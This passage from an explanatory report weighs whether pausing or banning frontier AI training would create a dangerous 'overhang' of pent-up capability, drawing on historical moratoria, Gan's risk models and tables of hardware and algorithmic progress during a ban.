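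The researcher suggested three reasons why overhang might be rare. First, governments seldom lift a restriction completely. When biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, for example, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Second, a ban drives away investors and skilled people, and while the money might return quickly, the people would take longer. Third, if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for an input, that input improves more slowly. This applies directly to AI, which is one of the main markets for advanced chips.

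Critics replied that worldwide pauses on strategically important technologies are so rare that a search could hardly have found an example. One critic proposed the American navy as an example. Treaties had limited its fleet of aircraft carriers for years while aircraft kept improving, and the fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. The researcher concluded that the available data on fleet size were unreliable and that the war explained the growth. Critics also pointed to AI, where new hardware has often let researchers quickly beat old records with methods they already knew.

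Another reply is that a cap might lead researchers to search harder for algorithms that need less compute. While compute is growing, they look mainly for ways to use more of it. Some of the methods found under a cap could also work at large scale, so once the cap ended, AI could be more capable at a given amount of compute than if there had never been a cap. Sceptics doubt that companies are neglecting such large savings now, since the savings would already be worth a great deal of money.

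The historical search is therefore weak evidence against overhang. It shows that technologies do not always catch up after a pause, but it included no case in which development of a strategically vital technology stopped worldwide while its main input kept improving.

#### Whether the jump is worse than no limit

Even a large overhang doesn't make a limit harmful unless the jump is more dangerous than uninterrupted progress. Gan's models imply that it usually isn't. They attribute some of the danger to each month spent with a powerful AI and the rest to each step to a stronger one, however quickly developers take it. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. Developers who paused would reach each later level with more safety knowledge than they would have had otherwise.

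This result depends on safety research continuing to make progress during the pause. If researchers learn little without stronger models to study, they would start the jump barely better prepared than before, and the critics would have a good case. Gan allows for research becoming more productive as AI advances, but nobody has measured whether or how much it does.

#### When hardware and research stop too

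The first premise fails if governments also freeze chips and research. The next table shows how much further a dollar of hardware would go at the end of a ban, counting both better chips and better algorithms.

| Pace of progress during the ban | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Historical (3× software, 1.37× hardware) | 1,200× | 1.4 million× |
| Slowed by a ban (1.5× and 1.06×) | 10× | 100× |
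| Research stopped (hardware 1.06× only) | 1.3× | 1.8× |

So a ban that covers research and chips should produce much less overhang than a cap on training alone, and the measures that help a ban last also make its failure less sudden. In Gan's model, if compute stayed constant during the pause and then grew again as before, the takeoff period would still last 18 months. But even at the slowed pace, a ban that failed after 30 years would release a roughly millionfold gain.

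Some overhang would exist from the first day of a ban. The largest known training run used about 500 times as much compute as MIRI's treaty would allow, and the chips used for it would still exist. If the ban ended, companies could return to the old frontier within weeks. Destroying chips would remove this part of the overhang, but freezing production would not.

Governments that deliberately lift a pause can avoid a jump in capabilities by raising the limit in small steps and testing models at each one. They can't do this when someone breaches the limit. Overhang is therefore a greater concern for a permanent ban than for a pause, because a permanent ban has no planned exit and ends only if it fails or governments change their minds.
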